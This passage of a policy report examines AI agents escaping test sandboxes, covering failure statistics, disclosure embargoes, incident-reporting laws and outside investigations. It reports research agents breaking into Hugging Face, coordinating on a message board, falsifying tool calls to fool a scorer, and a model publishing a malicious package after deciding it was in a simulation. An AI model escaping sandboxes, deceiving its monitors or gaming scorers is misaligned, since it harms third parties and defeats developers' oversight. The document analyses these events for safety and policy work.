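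A program with many flaws may not stay that way, because maintainers can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. The decline that Ozment and Schechter observed might then happen much faster, but this depends on maintainers clearing their backlog of reported flaws.

### Why agents break the assumptions

The rule of three requires independent runs. If a tester gives an agent 30 tasks and runs each 100 times, the 3,000 runs may not be independent, because whether the agent misbehaves may depend mostly on the task. Four of Anthropic's six break-ins happened on the same task. In the extreme case, where all 100 runs of a task turn out the same way, the tester has only 30 independent observations. The rule then gives an upper limit of 3/30, or 10%, on the share of tasks that cause trouble, whereas 3,000 independent runs would give a limit of 0.1%.

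Agents that run at the same time can also affect one another, as they did in July when they shared discoveries on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group, and that agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone. Testing agents one at a time would not have shown this. If only one way out is left and each of 50 agents independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one does is 99.5%, and that agent can then tell the others.

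The failure rate may also change during a test, because agents learn as they search. Many fuzzers do this in a simple way, by building new inputs from earlier ones that produced something interesting. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, point out that the chance of discovering a particular error then rises over time, and propose estimates that allow for this. Statisticians are still improving these corrections. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme present an estimate with one-fifth the typical error of Good-Turing. Testers who relied on Good-Turing would waste seven times as much time before deciding to stop as those who used the new estimate.

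Similar corrections might help with agents, but unlike a fuzzer, which keeps doing roughly the same thing, an agent can change its approach completely. OpenAI's agents gave up on the programs they were supposed to attack and tried to get information about the scorer instead. An estimate based on their earlier attempts would have provided little information about Hugging Face.

Conditions can also differ between testing and use. Böhme describes a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find it, however long it runs. Similarly, a test that gives each agent its own package server would never produce a shared message board. Customers connect agents to tools that the developer did not test, and attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs. A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it believes its situation is real.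 Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package after convincing itself that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in a test it recognises may be a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

A test can count only the failures that the tester recognises. A fuzzer detects crashes, but it may trigger a flaw that gives it administrator rights and record nothing unusual. Similarly, an agent evaluation that checks only whether the agent submitted the right flag would give the same score if the agent broke into three other machines on the way.

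According to Böhme, such estimates give the chance that an attacker with similar or lesser resources and tools will find something the tester missed. They don't cover stronger attackers, and developers keep producing stronger models. In Google DeepMind's prompt injection tests, each of the weaker Gemini models made up to 15,000 failed attempts on Gemini 4 Argon. The rule of three would put the success rate after 15,000 failures below 0.02%, or about three successes in the next 15,000 attempts, but the stronger attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios.

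A new model can therefore cancel the benefit of a repair. In the example with two routes, closing one lowers the old model's chance of escape from 19% to 10%. If the next model has a 30% chance of finding the remaining route, it is more likely to escape than the old model was before the repair.

### Why a capability evaluation gives a lower bound

An agent that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but one that fails may still be capable, because the evaluators may have given it poor tools, too little time or an unhelpful prompt. A capability evaluation therefore usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Evaluators try to raise that bound by switching off filters, as OpenAI did with ExploitGym, and by allowing more attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time on a single attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 200.

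Scores can also be too high, as they would have been if OpenAI's agents had simply submitted the flags they had generated.

To test a model's hacking ability safely, evaluators also need to know roughly how capable it is beforehand. OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness in its research environment based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack, but the sandbox was adequate only if that ability was limited.

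Developers also cannot infer everything a model can do from what they trained it to do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it had not explicitly trained the model to be so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

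Anthropic was already testing for the ability to carry out such attacks, and it did not say that the ability was impossible to foresee. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice, though anyone who looked only at its results might have concluded that such attacks were still out of reach. A model that gets better at writing code will probably also get better at spotting mistakes in it, so the direction of the jump was easier to predict than its size.

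### Capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR measures models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes skilled people, and most of the tasks are in software. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

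One reason is that evaluators run out of difficult tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, evaluators can't use them to measure how much more it can do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and evaluators had often guessed how long a person would need for them instead of timing someone.

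METR's November update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which are harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage of the update. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

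These tests mainly cover software and research, so they are only indirect evidence about hacking. But security evaluators face the same shortage of hard tasks. If a model solves every exercise in a hacking test, the evaluator learns little more than that the model is at least that good. If models cannot yet reliably write good evaluations, people will have to keep producing harder ones as the models improve.

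### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before millions of people start using it, so some failures can be too rare to turn up in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast them. For each test query, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will give a particular unwanted response. These probabilities may be tiny, but they vary, and the highest ones matter most. The researchers look at how the highest probabilities grow as they add queries, then extrapolate to much larger numbers of queries using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. In their experiments, the forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

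*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same theory to estimate the probability that at least one of n future queries will be more dangerous than some threshold. If a fraction f of queries exceeds the threshold, this probability is 1 − (1 − f)^n. Suppose f is one in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including a dangerous one, but a million customer queries will almost certainly include several.

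This method improves on the rule of three because it uses more than whether each run passed or failed. It counts a query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts as a warning, even if the tester never sees that answer. It still assumes that future queries resemble the tested ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests taking test queries from earlier use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new evidence arrives.

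Red-teamers instead search directly for inputs that cause failures. They may find inputs that no customer would ever type, or miss real dangers because they searched in the wrong place. Forecasting avoids the first problem but shares some of the second, since researchers have to specify a behaviour before they can estimate its probability. They could ask how often a model will explain how to make a poison, but in April 2026 few people would have thought to ask how often agents would build a message board out of the folder names on a package server.

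### Planning from the trend

Despite this uncertainty, a developer can plan for steadily more capable agents without predicting the particular flaw, because progress in general has been fairly regular. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow roughly tenfold in a year.

The growth rate also seems robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, which would put yearly growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For planning, an error of that size means being about four months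 early or late. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Trends can also change. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated from past progress, allowed for some acceleration, and predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this prediction much too conservative. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so extrapolating from earlier years would have underestimated later progress.

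Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and half-hour tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

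Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such trends greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using the trend to predict when AI will replace researchers, but it is probably weaker for security, because breaking into a computer resembles a benchmark task more than most office work does. An agent can usually tell at once whether a stolen password works, and it can keep trying if it doesn't.

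The trend is therefore good enough for some decisions, although developers can't use it to predict which program their agents will break next or how likely a given sandbox is to fail. It suggests that engineers who designed a sandbox a year ago were planning for agents with about a tenth of today's time horizon, and that they should expect the next model to find flaws the current one has missed. Nobody could have named the Artifactory flaws in advance, but OpenAI had less reason to be surprised that its agents found some, because the agents had already used one to reach the internet in May. A court may likewise ask whether a developer could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if nobody could have foreseen how it would happen.

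## Disclosure, reporting and investigation

When an agent uses an unknown flaw to break into somebody's system, its developer may need to inform three parties. The maker of the flawed software needs technical details to write a patch. The owner of the system needs to know what the agent read, took and changed. The authorities may need to know because they can warn other organisations and demand answers. In July OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory within about a day of finding the damage, but it did not contact Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. US laws on AI may not have required it to tell the authorities.

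Developers can easily confuse these duties. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the victim of a break-in, about a "security vulnerability", as if it were writing to a software maker. The routine that grew out of the Morris worm deals mainly with software makers, so it offers much less guidance on what to tell victims and governments.

### How an embargo works

A finder who reports a flaw usually agrees to an embargo, a period in which both sides keep the flaw secret while the maker prepares a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common limit. If the maker has no patch by then, the finder publishes anyway, which discourages makers from ignoring reports.

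Keeping a flaw secret puts users at risk, because they go on running the program without knowing that they should switch it off or watch it more closely. That risk is justified if a fix is on its way and attackers will not find the flaw first. If attackers already know about the flaw, the embargo withholds the information only from defenders.

The risk of keeping a flaw secret during an embargo depends on how quickly somebody else, possibly an attacker, could find it. Suppose this takes a year on average and is equally likely to happen on any day. The chance that it happens during a 90-day embargo is then 1 − e^(−90/365), or about 22%. If AI tools cut the average to 30 days, the chance rises to 95%. Shortening the embargo to 14 days would reduce it to 37%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the second finder may be honest. Still, an embargo that was suitable when people searched without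 AI could be far too long when they search with it.

The researcher Himanshu Anand thinks AI tools already lead many people to find the same flaw at about the same time. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Anand quotes someone who sorts incoming reports and sees waves of near-duplicates within days of a discovery made with an AI tool. Anand asks how many others find a flaw and stay quiet if ten honest researchers find it. Anand also used a language model to turn published patches for React, a popular web framework, into a working attack in 30 minutes, which used to take experienced engineers days. Users therefore have less time to install a patch after the embargo ends, though attackers still ignore most published flaws.

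### Probes within ten minutes

Embargoes are especially difficult for open-source projects, because their programmers often discuss a fix in public before releasing it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described what happened to one such fix in August 2026.

The flaw was in cohttp, an OCaml library for building web servers. It allowed path traversal, in which a visitor requests a specially written address and receives a file from outside the folder the server is meant to share. According to CIRCL's vulnerability database entry, *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), someone reported the flaw on 11 August, the proposed fix became public on 14 August, and the project released the corrected version on 20 August. Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. But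 Willison (2026) reports that Madhavapeddy's own website began receiving requests that tried this kind of attack about ten minutes after the fix became public.

Madhavapeddy then tested how much an attacker would need to know. Claude Fable refused to look for the flaw, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working attack in under a minute from a vague description, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough. If so, an embargo would have to hide the existence and type of a flaw as well as its details.

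The probes are weaker evidence than the experiment, which shows more directly that a hint can be enough. Automated scanners try path traversal on websites all the time, so the timing of the probes could be partly a coincidence, and a probe is not a successful attack. The experiment also shows that one model's refusal gives little protection when another model will comply.

Linux developers have had the same problem. Some fix a flaw in public while telling only a closed list of engineers why the change matters. In one recent case, an outsider noticed the change, worked out its purpose and published it, which ended the embargo early.

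Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026). This is sensible, but maintainers are already short of time. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. The project received about 20 security reports on GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three-quarters of them contained something that needed attention, so Craig-Wood could not ignore them. CVE numbers now take three to four weeks instead of two or three days, so rclone has to release fixes without them. Users who rely on the CVE catalogue then hear about a flaw weeks after attackers could have read the patch.

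### The PHP embargo and OpenAI's plan

By some estimates, more than 70% of the world's websites run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026 researchers found two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on such sites. The security company Calif found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and fix flaws. Another company, Wiz, independently found both, also with the help of AI.

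According to Wiz's timeline, reproduced in Willison (2026), Wiz discovered the first flaw on 19 August and reported both on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October. The wait for acknowledgement took up 28 of the 58 days between report and release. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort by a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies, so some of the work may have started earlier than these dates suggest.

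On the day of the release, OpenAI published a plan for handling similar flaws in future. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use advanced AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Selected organisations get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example, and a security company might write rules that block the attack.
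3. The responders bring in governments. For PHP, they contacted the White House, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plans are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help operators install the patch.

The maintainers decide who hears about a flaw early by considering whether an organisation protects others, how long it needs to prepare and whether it can keep a secret. Each recipient gets only the details its job requires. The group reconsiders the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repairs are putting users at risk.

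The plan deals sensibly with the possibility that attackers find a flaw before defenders do, but warning more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten recipients and about 39% with 50. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh early warning against the risk of leaks.

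The PHP case is mixed evidence for embargoes. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, judges that the companies almost kept the flaws quiet until the patches were ready, but that the process broke down at release. Many sites had gone offline in anticipation, and companies around the world hurried to install the patches. Working attacks were circulating more widely the same day, and Willison reports that a video had helped people develop them. Still, flaws of this size stayed mostly secret for two months after two teams had found them independently, which suggests that embargoes can still work when the finders cooperate.

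OpenAI also asks whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to enter and patch systems that they own or are authorised to manage, but have lost administrative access to. It imagines continuous scanning of the whole internet that would either alert a site's owner or repair the site directly. A repair made without the owner's permission would be hard to distinguish from a break-in.

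### When one flaw affects many models

The PHP plan ends with a patch, but many weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, and the same weakness may affect models from several companies. For example, a researcher could find wording that makes five companies' email agents follow a stranger's instructions.

An embargo cannot last until the problem is solved, since that might never happen. Publishing the exact wording of an attack would help attackers, but complete secrecy would leave customers connecting agents to mailboxes without knowing the risk. A reasonable compromise is a short embargo while developers add what protection they can, followed by a public description of the weakness that omits that wording. Customers could then restrict what their agents can reach. Madhavapeddy's experiment suggests that even this description might be enough for an attacker, so developers should have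 the restrictions ready before they publish it.

The researcher also has to work out whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The systems differ in the problems they accept and the information they collect. One OpenAI form has 7 fields, while MITRE's has 53. Only 3 of the 12 let people report anonymously. The survey found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so a researcher who wants to alert all of them has to fill in a separate form for each.

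The proposed remedy, FLARE-AI, is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Possessing such material can be illegal even as evidence, so the form directs those reporters to the proper authorities instead. Other reporters see only the questions relevant to their case. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

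The reporter also lists the affected systems on the form, which uses the list to suggest recipients from among dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The reporter then chooses which of them receive the report. The report is in a standard, machine-readable format, so recipients can sort it automatically and pass it on. Longpre and colleagues developed the form with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations, and several recipients have committed to connecting their systems to it.

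This would help someone who finds a weakness in five email agents, but it would not give the developers a fix or settle when the researcher may publish. Sending the details to many recipients also makes leaks more likely, and Longpre and colleagues warn that a central source of reports could attract attackers. To reduce this risk, FLARE-AI does not store the reports itself. Researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to faster repairs.

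FLARE-AI accepts reports of incidents that had no attacker, so a developer could use it to describe an agent that broke out of a sandbox. However, its makers present it as a coordination tool, and it does not prepare reports in the form that particular regulators require. A developer would still have to file any legally required report separately.

### The days when Hugging Face did not know its attacker

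OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds while using other companies' products, which seems to include Artifactory. But the policy concerns reports to software makers and open-source maintainers, and OpenAI also needed to tell Hugging Face, which was the victim of an attack.

Data breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that lost the data, because the intruder is not expected to come forward. Under the EU's data protection law, for example, a company usually has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to tell the regulator. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. An AI developer whose agents break into a system is an unusual intruder because it keeps records of the attack and may want to help, but it can do so only once it realises that its agents were responsible.

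ElcomSoft, which makes forensic software, notes that five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the intrusion and OpenAI's public admission. Hugging Face could close the holes and replace stolen credentials without knowing who the attacker was. But it couldn't easily tell whether the intruder wanted to sell data or sabotage models, or whether more agents were preparing to return. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

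OpenAI had the agents' messages and transcripts, which could have helped answer these questions. If it had noticed the attack on 11 July, it could also have stopped the agents itself. By the time it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the information was useful mainly for working out what had happened and checking that the clean-up was complete.

Other victims may have been less likely to notice an attack. OpenAI later reported that its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Services Australia received its first message 83 days after the break-in on 19 June, and OpenAI had documented the intrusion 29 days before that message. Failure to detect the intrusion largely explains the delay in July, but it does not explain the last four weeks of the Australian delay.

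A developer can warn a victim before it understands why its agents misbehaved, and explain later. A useful first message would include when the agent got in, which addresses it came from, which files and credentials it reached, and whether it might still be active. It would also help to send the message to the victim's incident response team instead of an inbox for tip-offs.

In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien propose making attackers easier to identify by having agents that interact with critical infrastructure carry lasting identifiers that others can verify. They also propose a common format for alerts about attacks by agents, and an exchange where major AI and cloud companies would share information to detect and stop hostile agents. Identifiers would help most with agents that stay on their permitted routes. An agent that has taken over someone else's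 machine might appear to come from that machine, as OpenAI's agents could have in July. An exchange might have worked better in that case, since Hugging Face had seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and could have asked whose it was.

### Applying the state laws to the July attack

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define identically. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Arnold and Llerena applied this definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). They concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report.

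Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

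The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three elements:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
- It does so in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote, it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to complete their tasks. The case for deception is stronger now because Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had falsified tool calls while looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI could still argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, and that the falsified calls were small tests. But OpenAI also relies on transcripts to find out what its agents did, so the first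 element looks more likely to be met than it did in July.

The second element is also arguably met, because OpenAI designed the evaluation to make models attack particular programs inside a test environment, not to make them deceive the company or attack a real business. On a broader reading, any hacking test invites an agent to get around restrictions, but that reading would exempt many of the incidents from which a government might learn most.

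Arnold and Llerena consider the third element the hardest to satisfy. More capable hacking agents could do more harm, but so could most improved models, and the attack was a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. However, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous crime and loss of control. The July attack involved conduct of both kinds. The third element also requires only evidence of increased risk, so the catastrophe need not have happened. The law does not specify how much more likely a catastrophe must become, so a developer has considerable room to decide that it has nothing to report.

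California's officials took the narrower view. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their findings on falsified transcripts. The office later said the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The hearing's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

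Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that, under the definition, a developer can't tell whether it must report an incident until it has investigated it. The developer may need weeks to establish whether its agents were deceptive or what the incident shows about future risk. They suggest requiring a short report whenever an incident is unexpected, shows advanced ability in a dangerous field, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify on all three grounds. They would keep narrower definitions for reports that take more work.

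Officials might have had much the same argument under SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July attack. Its definition of an incident did include models that act without a user's request, but it also required the incident to increase the risk of a critical harm. The bill would have made more difference by requiring annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not.

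### What a report would have told the authorities

Even if SB 53 had applied, the report could have been very short. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the required contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, the law's term for the most advanced models. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat, according to Brookings. OpenAI publicly announced its role within two days of the alarm that led it to discover that role, so the California deadline would not have made it act sooner. But a required report might have made OpenAI answer questions that it could ignore in a public statement.

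The public would not have seen the report. CalMatters (2025) reports that people cannot obtain these documents through public records requests, and that companies can have trade secrets removed even from the versions sent to legislators and the governor. The state can also share reports with the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the incidents it learns of. Until then, another developer with a persistent research model could learn little from California's files, whereas a company that uses Artifactory can look up the software's flaws in the CVE catalogue.

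Covino and colleagues note that the US government does not require companies to report on models they use only internally, or on incidents involving those models. They recommend extending an existing voluntary information-sharing framework to cover models as soon as companies begin using them internally. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the July attack. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but had obtained little by early September, according to Mission Local.

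Voluntary disclosure has answered many of the questions that Arnold and Llerena asked in July, such as how OpenAI detected the attack and whether there had been earlier warnings. But OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the test continue in June. A regulator with the power to investigate could have asked about this.

### European deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets much shorter deadlines for ordinary software. Since 11 September 2026, makers that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, along with severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Makers must send these reports to a national response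 team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules. The table compares the first deadlines with those in California and New York.

| Law | What developers or makers must report | First deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | In force |
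| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaws and severe incidents affecting a product | 24 hours | Reporting duties in force |
| EU, AI Act: high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and critical infrastructure | Postponed until December 2027 or later |
| EU, AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force |

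A Cyber Resilience Act report about Artifactory would have come from its maker, JFrog, and would have described the flaw but left out most of what mattered about the agents. It is not entirely clear that JFrog would have had to report even the flaw. The law defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used without the system owner's permission. OpenAI's agents had no permission to take over its server, but it is debatable whether software acting without instructions is a malicious actor. The duty would not have covered OpenAI's research model, because the model was not a product on the market.

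The AI Act comes closer to covering the agents' behaviour. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident still depends on harm, such as injury, serious damage to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. An accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. That rule could cover the part of the attack that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out, but it is less clear that it would apply to a research model that OpenAI never released.

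Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face much, because they all start when a company becomes aware of the problem. They could help other organisations if whoever receives the report passes the warning on. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act allows European authorities to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the US government could learn about an American company's incident from the EU.

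### Investigations by outsiders

In late July METR called on AI companies to record incidents systematically and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Its own report from May gave it reason to think that the Hugging Face incident was not isolated. The report covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions and, in some cases, tried to hide what they had done.

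According to The Decoder, METR wants an investigation to first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests a narrower one could provide the basic facts sooner.

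This is close to how governments investigate air accidents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the aviation regulator and can demand records and question staff. Manufacturers and airlines contribute experts, but the board writes the conclusions. It usually publishes preliminary facts within about a month and takes a year or more to determine the probable cause. Its purpose is to prevent further accidents, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

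The outside investigation of the July attack gave METR only part of what it had asked for.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What Wijk and colleagues had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No ability to run the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Answers to their questions from OpenAI staff |
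| Searches of training data, and experiments that remove parts of it | Nothing, because the causes in training were out of scope |

Wijk and colleagues expected to spend two days at OpenAI, but after they raised questions about the data, the company invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI could still decide what to leave out of scope. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that Wijk and colleagues' report was good but hardly touched on OpenAI's failures as an organisation. An air-accident investigator would normally examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft.

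Unlike investigators of plane crashes, investigators of AI incidents can repeat the event many times by running the same model under different conditions. They could put the research model on a clean server and see whether it builds a message board again. This would help distinguish a tendency in the model from an accident of the July set-up. Such tests are possible only if the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders use it, so deleting a dangerous model for safety may destroy the best evidence about it.

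Cost is a fair objection to thorough investigations, though probably not a decisive one for the largest developers. The outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. The events they studied took 3 million GPU hours by JFrog's figure, which would cost $6 million at an assumed rate of $2 an hour. Developers could not afford to investigate every failed hacking attempt this thoroughly, and smaller companies might struggle to fund even one such investigation. Full investigations therefore make sense only for the most serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could cover many of the rest in periodic reports. They also suggest that after an urgent incident, developers could send a brief notice first and the details once they have it under control.

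Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Transcripts and training data can reveal how a company builds its models, and a detailed account of an attack may help someone repeat it. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report contained more than 100. Investigators can see more than they publish, so this restriction did not necessarily weaken their conclusions. But under the terms of their work, OpenAI made the final decision about what was confidential, even though it was the company being investigated. A public body could hear the company's objections and then decide for itself.

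Investigations might also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Under a voluntary system, the company that discloses most attracts the most scrutiny. A legal duty to report would spread that scrutiny more evenly among competitors, but a badly designed one could discourage them from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its six break-ins because it chose to review 141,006 runs. If finding them had triggered an expensive investigation while ignoring them cost nothing, its lawyers might have advised against the review. Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by checking less. They also suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove their names.

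Aviation has a system of this kind for lesser incidents. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and other aviation workers, and the regulator generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Anonymity works partly because there are so many pilots. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, and readers would know which one had reported 700 agents breaking into a model-hosting site even if the report left out its name. Anonymity would therefore give these companies little protection, so governments that want candid reports will probably have to limit how the reports can be used, both by the courts and by governments themselves.

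## Precautions that work without knowing the flaw in advance

An investigation starts only after an agent has got into somebody's system. To prevent a break-in or limit the damage, a developer needs protections that work even when nobody knows which flaw the agent will use. Computer security has plenty of these, most much older than AI agents. Some restrict what a program can reach, and others help people notice a break-in early and stop it. They all have drawbacks, usually that they also get in the way of useful work.

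### Restricting what an agent can reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a person or program gets only the access its job requires. An email agent that can read messages and write drafts, but not send anything, cannot resign on its user's behalf, however cleverly an attacker words an email. But the user then has to send every reply. The owner also has to work out beforehand what access the agent will need, which is hard when people want the agent because it decides for itself how to do a task.

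Isolating an agent from the internet, the machine it runs on and other agents protects outsiders from whatever goes wrong inside. But a programming agent with no outside connection can't install packages or look anything up, which is why OpenAI gave its agents Artifactory. Isolation can also provoke the behaviour that developers want to contain. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in May because their tasks needed files they could not get. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns that agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is impossible, and asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each task has a solution.

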